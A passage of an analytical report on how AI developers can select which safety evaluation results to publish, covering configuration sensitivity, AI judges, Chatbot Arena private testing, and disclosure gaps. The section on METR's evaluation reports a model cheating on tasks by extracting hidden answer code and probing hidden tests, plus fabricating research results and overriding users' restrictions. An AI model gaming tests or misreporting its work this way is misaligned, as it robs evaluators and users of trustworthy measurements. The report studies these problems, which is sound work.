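| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 39.5% | 60.8% |

If these questions had tested a dangerous capability and the release rule had required a score below 50%, nine of the 12 models would have passed in some configurations and failed in others.

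Models with similar scores swapped ranks most easily. In one pair, the models were 0.1 points apart in the standard configuration, and the lower-scoring model came out ahead in 21 of the 26 configurations. Another pair, 8.2 points apart, never swapped. But a clear lead could also reverse. Gemma 4 31B led Llama 3.3 70B by 4.8 points in the standard configuration but scored lower in eight others.

Parupudi also compared neighbouring models on only the questions that each of them got right in every configuration or wrong in every configuration. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on a single question, and two differed on a few questions but had equal totals. These results do not show that the models are equally good, and Parupudi does not claim that they are. Only 72 to 336 questions per pair met the condition, and two models of similar ability will rarely differ on a question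 that each answers so consistently. The comparison does show how few answers stay right or stay wrong in every configuration.

### Which of two models looks safer

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how often the configuration changes which of two models appears safer. It tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were run in 48 configurations. In 36 of these, the model wrote its own answers, and the configurations combined four prompts, three levels of randomness and zero, three or five worked examples. The other 12 used likelihood scoring with the same prompts and numbers of examples. The fifth benchmark works only with likelihood scoring, so it had 12 configurations.

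For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the configurations in which each model scored higher, then divided the smaller count by the total to get the minority share. If model A looks safer in 30 of 48 configurations and model B in 18, the minority share is 18/48, or 37.5%. A share of zero means no configuration reverses the ranking, and the maximum is 50%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations | Minority share for the least stable pair | Orders of the three models observed, out of six |
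|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 48 | 48% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 44% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 35% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 48 | 29% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25% | 3 |

On XSTest, the developer of any of the three models could have found a configuration that put its own model first.

These shares are for the least stable of the three pairs on each benchmark. The measure also counts any difference in score, even one answer out of about 295, so some of the reversals may be statistical ties. Li and colleagues fixed the configurations before testing but, as they acknowledge, chose which results to highlight afterwards.

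A benchmark's name doesn't specify the configuration either. Li and colleagues ran nominally the same tests on Qwen 2.5 in three widely used software packages, and the scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each package drew its own 300 questions and scored a different kind of answer, so the researchers could not tell which difference affected the scores most. A developer that reports a TruthfulQA score without naming the package omits a choice that can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

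### Answer formats and scaffolds

Larger commercial models are also sensitive to the configuration. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on four safety benchmarks with 2,617 questions in total. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason, use simple tools and look at the results before answering.
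- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first draft.
- Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers.

Gringras preregistered the main study, which produced 60,112 scored answers. The share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. These averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On a benchmark of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The models' developers would therefore have a reason to report the map-reduce result for Llama 4 and omit it for Opus 4.6.

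In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A developer seeking release could report knowledge in multiple-choice form and safety in open-ended form to get the higher score on each. The models' ranking also changed with the format. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple-choice form but lost by 60% to 75% in open-ended form. Software marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the open-ended ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the marking. This limitation matters for explaining the gap but much less for selection, because a developer that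 chooses a format usually gets its marking method too.

Even with the configuration fixed, a developer can choose which questions to emphasize. BBQ includes questions that the accompanying passage answers and others that it leaves open. With the critic, the models correctly said that the answer was unknown on 98.6% of the open questions, up from 96.8%, but their accuracy on the questions that the passage answered fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Reporting only the open questions would make the critic look like an improvement.

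### The specification curve

An evaluator still has choices to make after the model has given all its answers. Suppose that 8 of 200 answers are clearly unsafe, 4 are partly unsafe and 6 are unreadable because the software cut them off. The release rule limits the failure rate to 5%.

| Partly unsafe answers | Unreadable answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | Leave out | 8/194 = 4.1% |
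| Count as unsafe | Leave out | 12/194 = 6.2% |
| Count as safe | Count as unsafe | 14/200 = 7.0% |
| Count as unsafe | Count as unsafe | 18/200 = 9.0% |

The model passes in only one of the four analyses. A developer could report only that one without rerunning the test or changing any answers.

To make a specification curve, a researcher lists the defensible analysis choices, calculates the result for every combination and plots the results from lowest to highest. A grid below the plot usually marks the choices behind each point, so a reader can see which choices change the result. If every point is on the same side of the release threshold, choosing among these analyses cannot change the decision. If the points lie on both sides, the reader can see whether the reported result is typical or unusual.

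Gringras drew two specification curves. The main one covered 18 analyses, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. The loss of safety under map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18. The second, exploratory curve varied nine choices and covered 384 analyses. In 74% of these, the critic significantly improved safety, although the study's main analysis found a small but significant decline of 0.8 points. A developer that wanted to advertise the critic could have chosen from hundreds of favourable analyses.

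The 74% is not the probability that the critic improves safety, because the analyses share much of their data and the percentage would change if the researcher added or removed options. Someone who wanted a reassuring curve could fill it with minor variations on a favourable analysis.

The scoring method had some of the largest effects on the conclusions. Gringras used an AI judge to decide whether models had refused requests, and compared it with a simpler keyword search. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It tends to misclassify an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance with a harmful request. In another part of the project, a programming error in the scoring software produced a false gap of 48 points. Gringras discovered this by reading the answers alongside their scores.

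Gringras discloses several departures from the preregistered plan, including a different statistical model, an additional AI model and far fewer analyses in the specification curves than the 1,000 to 2,000 planned. The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge, so Gringras replaced them. The large effect of map-reduce remained after these changes and further checks. The small decline under ReAct was less robust, since it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

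### Running the same test again

A developer can also keep the prompts and scoring fixed and vary only the randomness of the answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (settings that control how random the answers are) and five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws). An AI judge classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

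The classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. The average was 24.9%. The average fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as full help, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single answers with the most common classification among all 20 answers. A single answer gave the wrong classification for about 7.5% of requests. That figure combines all four temperatures, but developers usually test at a single temperature. When Larsen compared single answers with the most common classification among the five answers at the same temperature, the error rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

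Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests at temperature 0, although a model at that setting should in principle give the same answer every time. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's calculations probably caused the variation. The judge was also inconsistent, since the classification changed for 81 of Qwen 2.5's requests at temperature 0, and in at least nine of these cases the five answers were identical.

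These figures describe individual requests, and many of the changes cancel out in an overall refusal rate. Suppose a model always behaves the same way on 788 of the 876 requests and refuses each of the other 88 half the time. The number of refusals then has a standard deviation of √(88 × 0.25), or about 4.7, which is 0.5 percentage points of the overall rate. Reporting the best of ten runs would improve the rate by about 0.8 points on average.

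Repeating the test helps a developer far more when the rule allows no failures. Suppose a model must refuse 50 especially serious requests, and it always refuses 49 of them but refuses the last one only half the time. It has a 50% chance of passing one run and a 99.9% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Choosing the requests can matter more than repeating the test. Larsen found that requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than the rest. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same classification. They also had the highest rate of full compliance, at 46%. A developer could raise its model's refusal rate by leaving these requests out, on the reasonable ground that copying text is not a safety problem.

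### Choosing the judge

The simplest way to get a different result may be to have another judge mark the same answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and asked four models to reply. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information or ask for it, and a bad one would give a confident answer anyway. The same four models then served as judges of all 200 replies. The table gives the share of each model's replies that each judge considered overconfident:

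| Judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 14% | 16% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 22% | 22% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 33% | 26% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 36% | 26% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it judged itself and third when Afrasyab combined all four judges. Its lead over Grok under its own judgement was one reply out of 50, so the change in rank is weak evidence by itself. The change in its rate, from 14% to as much as 36%, matters more. If the limit were 20%, GPT-5.5 would pass with itself as the judge and fail with any of the other three.

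GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, so a preference for its own replies may explain only part of this gap. Adjusting for general leniency reduced the difference between its verdicts and the other judges' from 16 points to 11. With 50 conversations, Afrasyab could not rule out that the remaining difference was due to chance. Across all four models, there was some evidence that judges favoured their own company's model (*p* = 0.04), but because the study included only one model per company, it is unclear whether they favoured the company or a familiar style.

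The choice of human judge can also change the result. Afrasyab asked two independent clinicians to mark a sample of 50 replies. One accepted 52% and the other 70%, while the AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a much larger gap between methods of marking customer-service agents. Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or shop and can change bookings and orders. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 90 tasks under four arrangements of safeguards, three times each, which produced 2,160 conversations. Im marked every conversation in four ways:

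- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones.
- An AI judge read the conversation.
- The same judge read the conversation along with the company's policy.
- A simple rule checked whether the agent had changed the database only when the task called for a change.

The benchmark's scoring passed 53% of the conversations, while the AI judge passed about 96% of the same ones. The two methods agreed on only 56.2% of them. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, so a consistency check would not have revealed a problem.

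To compare the methods' accuracy, Im and a colleague marked 120 conversations by hand. After weighting for how Im had chosen the sample, the benchmark's scoring matched their overall verdict 77% of the time, the simple rule 66% and the judge 50%. Nearly all the judge's mistakes about whether an agent had handled the task correctly were in the agent's favour. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a booking. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. A judge built on a stronger model passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the human markers considered correct.

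### Setting aside the weaker configurations

A critic could object that many of these configurations are just bad tests. If a scoring method cannot read a model's answers, for example, the low score says little about the model, and a competent evaluator would discard it. The experiments allow a partial check, because the researchers recalculated many of their results without the more doubtful settings:

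| Result | What to leave out | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place among 12 models | Likelihood scoring | Gemma 16, Qwen 8, others 2 | Gemma 16, Qwen 8 |
| Minority share on TruthfulQA | The step-by-step prompt and the most random setting | 48% | 41% |
| Minority share on CrowS-Pairs | The step-by-step prompt | 25% | 0% |
| Loss of safe or correct answers under map-reduce, by model | Sub-questions without the answer options | 7.5 to 30.5 points | 1.5 to 10.5 points |
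| Requests with changing classifications, two models | Answers on which two judges disagree | 26.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5's overconfident replies | GPT-5.5 as its own judge | 14% | 30% |

The objection explains a large part of some effects. Map-reduce often removed the answer options when it divided a multiple-choice question, so the model had to answer without them. On 200 questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. On TruthfulQA, the order of Li and colleagues' three models never changed within the 12 likelihood configurations. But the minority share was still 36% among the 36 configurations with written answers. On ToxiGen, dropping the doubtful settings raised the minority share from 35% to 44%.

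Parupudi's result also depends on whether numbering the options with digits is a fair test. Without the digit format and likelihood scoring, Gemma wins 16 of the remaining 18 configurations and Qwen wins two. Numbering options is common, but Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers the software could not read. Some of Qwen's wins may therefore reflect how Gemma formatted its answers more than what it knew.

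The objection is strongest for tests of capability, where a low score may only mean that the evaluator failed to elicit what the model can do. In Parupudi's data, nearly every model's standard score was close to its highest. If the decision-maker used each model's highest score, Gemma 4 31B would rank first by more than four points, and most of the disagreement between configurations would disappear. OpenAI's instruction to test dangerous capabilities with the strongest available settings follows the same reasoning.

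For tests of behaviour, no such principle determines which configuration is correct. A model may be more sycophantic in multiple-choice questions than in conversation, and users may encounter it in both. Gringras's open-ended and multiple-choice tests are both defensible, and so are Larsen's different seeds. A developer eager for release would choose the configuration with the highest safety score.

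An evaluator also has to know which configurations are worse. Because the benchmark supplied correct outcomes and two people marked a sample, Im could show that the AI judge was unreliable. Companies that use such judges often have neither. If a developer decides which configurations are bad after seeing their scores, removing them becomes another way to select results.

### From benchmarks to release decisions

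None of the six experiments includes the tests that matter most for release, such as tests of whether a model could help to build a weapon or break into a well-defended network. Parupudi, Li and colleagues, and Larsen used open-weight models that are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Gringras and Afrasyab tested large commercial models, but on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, refusals and medical caution. Gringras leaves open whether tests for deception or knowledge of dangerous weapons would be as sensitive to format.

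Larger models may be more or less sensitive to configuration. Among the 12 models Parupudi tested, the one that scored best in the standard configuration also had the widest range of scores, so ability alone did not make results stable. But the largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the tests used only multiple-choice questions. Tests of dangerous capability often involve long tasks with many tools, which give evaluators more choices but may also make failures easier to recognize.

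Several of the experiments measured changes in how models ranked, whereas a release rule usually compares one model with a threshold. A tiny change in scores can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models without affecting the release of either, and a change that moves every score across the threshold can leave a model's rank the same. The percentages in these studies therefore can't be converted into a chance that selective reporting would change a release decision. That chance depends mainly on how close the model's score is to the threshold and which configurations the decision-maker would accept.

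In all six studies, researchers tried many configurations to publish the differences between them, and none of the researchers observed a developer choosing what to report. A developer that ran only Parupudi's standard configuration would have reported 88.0% for Gemma 4 31B without selecting among results, and that score is within a point of the highest available.

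## What published reports and leaderboards show

In the experiments on test configurations, the researchers published both the results that agreed and those that disagreed, but a developer's safety report contains only what the developer decided to include. To show that the developer selected its results, an outsider would have to know that it had other true results and left them out because of what they showed. Public evidence rarely establishes both facts. More often, it shows that a developer had the opportunity to select results, or that its report lacks details a careful reader would need.

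### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented opportunity for strategic selection is on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous AI answers. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. When voters pick a winner between two models, they choose the higher-scoring one about 64% of the time if it leads by 100 points and about 51% of the time if it leads by 10.

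Developers can test unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names and then publish the score of only the version they release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count these private versions. They collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and worked out which company had made each anonymous model, partly from the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 10 versions to Google, one to the small company Reka, and 27 to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

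Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site. They disclosed this, and that Cohere submitted four private versions during the study as an experiment.

Meta had results from 27 private versions to choose from, but Singh and colleagues never saw those scores. Meta may have released the version that scored highest, or it may have chosen one for its speed or cost. Some of the 27 may have been early attempts that nobody considered releasing.

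Singh and colleagues also point to how quickly the top position changed hands. One of Google's Gemini models reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took first place a day later. They argue that no company could develop a new model that fast, so Google was probably testing several versions at once. This is plausible, but evidence of parallel testing doesn't show what Google did with the scores.

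### How much the private tests could gain

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose model versions score 1200 on average and who publishes the best one. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. If the scores were normally distributed, these gains would imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively.

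In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily, so the simulated gain had nothing to do with real scores on the site. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The difference between this estimate and the simulated gain shows how much the result depends on the spread.

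The estimates are so far apart partly because they measure different things. LMArena's figure covers only the gain from luck in the votes. In the simulation, the versions also differ in how much voters really like them, so some of the gain comes from finding a more popular version. LMArena considers this a benefit of the site because it helps developers identify their best models. Singh and colleagues consider it unfair if only some developers can do it, since a company with weaker models on average could then outrank a company that submits one version of a stronger model. A customer who wants to know which available model people prefer has little reason to mind, but the score would mislead a reader who takes it as a sign of how good the company's models generally are.

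New votes correct only the part of a score gain that is due to luck. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. If the site pools old and new votes, an 11-point gain due to luck in the first 3,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points by the time the label was removed, and to about 1 point after 27,000 fresh votes.

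Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real site, submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names without telling LMArena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with two identical models. That is correct, since the 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 15 points. But with errors of this size, a developer that reported only the better score of two identical copies would still gain about 6 points on average.

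Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Cohere had considered releasing either one, and each was slightly better on some internal benchmarks. Singh and colleagues say that a clear lead on a leaderboard can tip the choice between such versions, though they do not document a case in which it did.

Private testing can also give a developer more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected from the site rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data used in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions marked by an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Any such gain would come from training a model for the test, not from selecting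 results.

The two sides also disagree about whether the opportunity to test privately was secret. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and they found no academic laboratory using it. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had helped xAI or OpenAI test.

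LMArena also said it designed its policy to stop developers from reporting the highest score they obtained in testing, because it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found this reply disappointing. The rule prevents a developer from advertising one version's score and releasing another. But a developer can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score, and the public never learns how the others did.

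### The Llama 4 version that users could not download

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed that even this protection could fail. The company promoted the model's high position on Chatbot Arena, but the version on the site was an "experimental chat version" that users could not download. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version ranked second, while the standard version, which LMArena tested later, ranked 32nd. The two versions' scores were closer than their ranks suggest because many models on the site have nearly the same score.

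Meta had acknowledged using the experimental version of Llama 4. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When the site adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. According to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*, Meta had not broken the site's rules at the time, and a spokesperson said the company often tests different configurations.

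In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top of the leaderboard. He said the released version, which had no such tuning, ranked lower. He presented this as a reason to distrust the benchmark, and said Meta had found that optimizing too much for such tests made its own products worse.

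Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the original Llama, so this may be second-hand knowledge. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, had earlier denied a different accusation, that the company trained its models on test questions.

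This is the clearest public example of a major developer choosing which results to present based on the impression they make. However, Meta presented one model's score alongside the release of another, rather than choosing among results for the same model. Its audience was customers and programmers, and there is no public evidence that the people who approved the release were misled. LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. Zuckerberg may have reacted this way because he had not known what his team was doing, or because he was angry about the bad publicity.

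An innocent scoring change after the same launch helped the developer. The testing company Artificial Analysis had been marking some multiple-choice answers wrong because the software did not recognize the phrase "The best answer is A". When it began to accept that wording, its overall index rose from 36 to 43 for Llama 4 Scout, the smaller model, and from 49 to 50 for Maverick. Artificial Analysis made the change after seeing the scores, but it had a good reason and announced the change, so readers could judge it for themselves.

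### One model, three time horizons

An evaluator can avoid suspicion of selective reporting by publishing every defensible score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026), METR used over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

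Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| How to score cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
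|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

There is a case for each of the three treatments. Counting the attempt as a failure makes sense because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. Leaving the attempt out allows for the possibility that the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success makes sense for a reader who wants to know what the model can achieve by any means, as someone worried about an attack might. Under a release rule with a limit of 50 hours, Sol would pass on the first estimate and fail on the other two.

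METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR also warned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have obtained different numbers.

METR, an outside evaluator, nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

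OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR could publish it, because METR had seen confidential information. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone as a result. But it also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

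OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 rates the model High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. High is a lower bar than Critical, so METR's conclusion that Sol did not reach Critical is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it did not reach High, but does not confirm it. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results in some cases. This behaviour had made METR's measurement so difficult.

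### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general problem-solving, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory during a long task.

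The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is a fair measure of how well Astra does with software that its developer built for it. OpenAI said at launch that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that it leaves almost no room for improvement. That description fits only the higher score, since Astra missed more than a third of the available credit with the standard harness.

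OpenAI's wording is consistent with selecting the more impressive result for customers. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so this was not concealment. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, reporting the 62.7% would make release easier, but under its own instruction to use the strongest available settings, OpenAI would have to report the 99.9%.

OpenAI itself reported two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model works with a computer's command line. According to R&D World, the model scored 88.8 on its own and 91.9 in "ultra" mode, where it hands parts of the work to other agents. In its openly selective launch post, OpenAI described the evaluations as "highlighting improved agentic capabilities" and promised a larger set when the model became widely available. Readers of such a post know that the company chose the tests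 to show off its model, but they can't tell how the model did on the tests the company left out.

In an update published in August, OpenAI explains its choice of settings more fully. It says it tests safe behaviour, such as responses to forbidden requests, at the model's lowest reasoning setting because most people use it that way. It tests capabilities at the maximum setting to find their upper limit. Stating one rule for each group of tests leaves less room for selection than choosing a setting for every test separately. Readers still cannot tell whether the model behaves better or worse when it reasons for longer, so they do not know whether the rule raises or lowers the safety scores.

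### What safety reports leave out

Several studies have examined whether safety reports give outside experts enough information to check them. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist they had helped write. For most tests, two researchers made separate assessments, and the whole group then settled any disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

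Together, the tests in the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, but no single test came close to that. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. For Gemini, the highest number was 5 of 19. None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They did not include an example question, a full account of how the evaluators had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

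The last of these omissions matters most for detecting selection. If a developer states in advance which result would show that a model is dangerous, readers can check whether it kept to that standard. Otherwise, the developer can explain away any score after seeing it.

One of the omissions hid a real difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both models may have been near the limit of what the easier format could measure.

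The details suggest that OpenAI did not choose the easier virology format to hide a dangerous improvement. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder one only after the o3 report came out. In the same report, OpenAI had made a different biology test harder by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, and it explained the change clearly. Reed and colleagues criticize OpenAI only for not explaining how the easier virology format might affect the result.

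Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison exaggerates the model's advantage. Readers of the original report would have learned that the model had improved, but not that it might already match specialists. Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores.

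The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. They also appeared before the STREAM checklist existed, and all three companies have since released newer models, but reporting still varies between companies. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the system card for OpenAI's model lacked the kind of investigation into alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's) that he would expect from Anthropic. He added that it did include enough to show that the model lied and overrode users' restrictions.

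### Before or after safeguards

A developer can also choose which version of the model to describe. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of dangerous questions when tested without its safety training, and that this training makes it refuse nine requests in ten, whatever their difficulty. The version that customers use would then score 6%. Both numbers are accurate, but under a rule that limits dangerous capability to 50%, the choice of which one to report would determine whether the model passes.

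Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely published both kinds of result:

| Developer and model | What it had published about dangerous capabilities or refusals |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a version with few refusals crossed certain thresholds, but no results after safeguards |
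| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results after safeguards only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A general statement that it had found no meaningful help to malicious users, without saying which version it tested |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | A brief check of how often the model complied with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | No safety results |

Anthropic published results from a model with few refusals. Such models tend to score higher on dangerous tasks and so look less safe, which is hard to explain if companies simply report whichever version looks safer. Google's choice is consistent with selective reporting, but equally consistent with testing the product it sells. Bowen and colleagues thought Google's choice especially inadequate for Gemini 1.5, because customers could remove the model's safeguards by retraining it with their own data.

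The labels that reports give to tested versions of a model can also mislead. Meta described some of its hacking tests as running "without guardrails", yet the models in those tests still refused some requests. Bowen and colleagues also could not tell how often Anthropic's "low-refusal" version refused. When a version still refuses some requests, its score can underestimate what the model can do, although the report's wording suggests a test of its full abilities. The researchers found no evidence that either company chose these labels to mislead.

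At the time, most outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, tested models with their safeguards in place, possibly because companies did not give them access to other versions. That has begun to change. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version.

### Why silence proves little

Many models come with no published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, The Indian Express reported in October. Only nine of those had a result published at or before launch. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, not general statements that a company had tested its models for safety.

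An average of 95 releases per company probably includes many small variants, which a company might reasonably not test one by one. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies, so its figures cannot show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. The firm notes that companies may have tested in private. It also found that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

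The economic argument about disclosure is that a missing result suggests a bad one, because a developer with a good result would publish it. That inference is weak when few developers publish. Suppose half of the 857 models would do badly in a safety test, and all 31 published results came from the other half. A model without a published result would then have about a 52% chance of being in the bad half, barely more than the 50% for a model picked at random.

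Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold results. An example question from a weapons test could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Contracts like the one between METR and OpenAI protect trade secrets. A developer trying to hide a bad result could give any of these reasons too, so an outsider can't tell from the reason alone whether the developer is hiding one.

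Outsiders also cannot count the runs behind a score in a safety report, because the record of those runs is usually on the developer's own computers. The Chatbot Arena tests took place on a public site, so researchers could count many of the versions Meta tested there, but they could not see how those versions performed.

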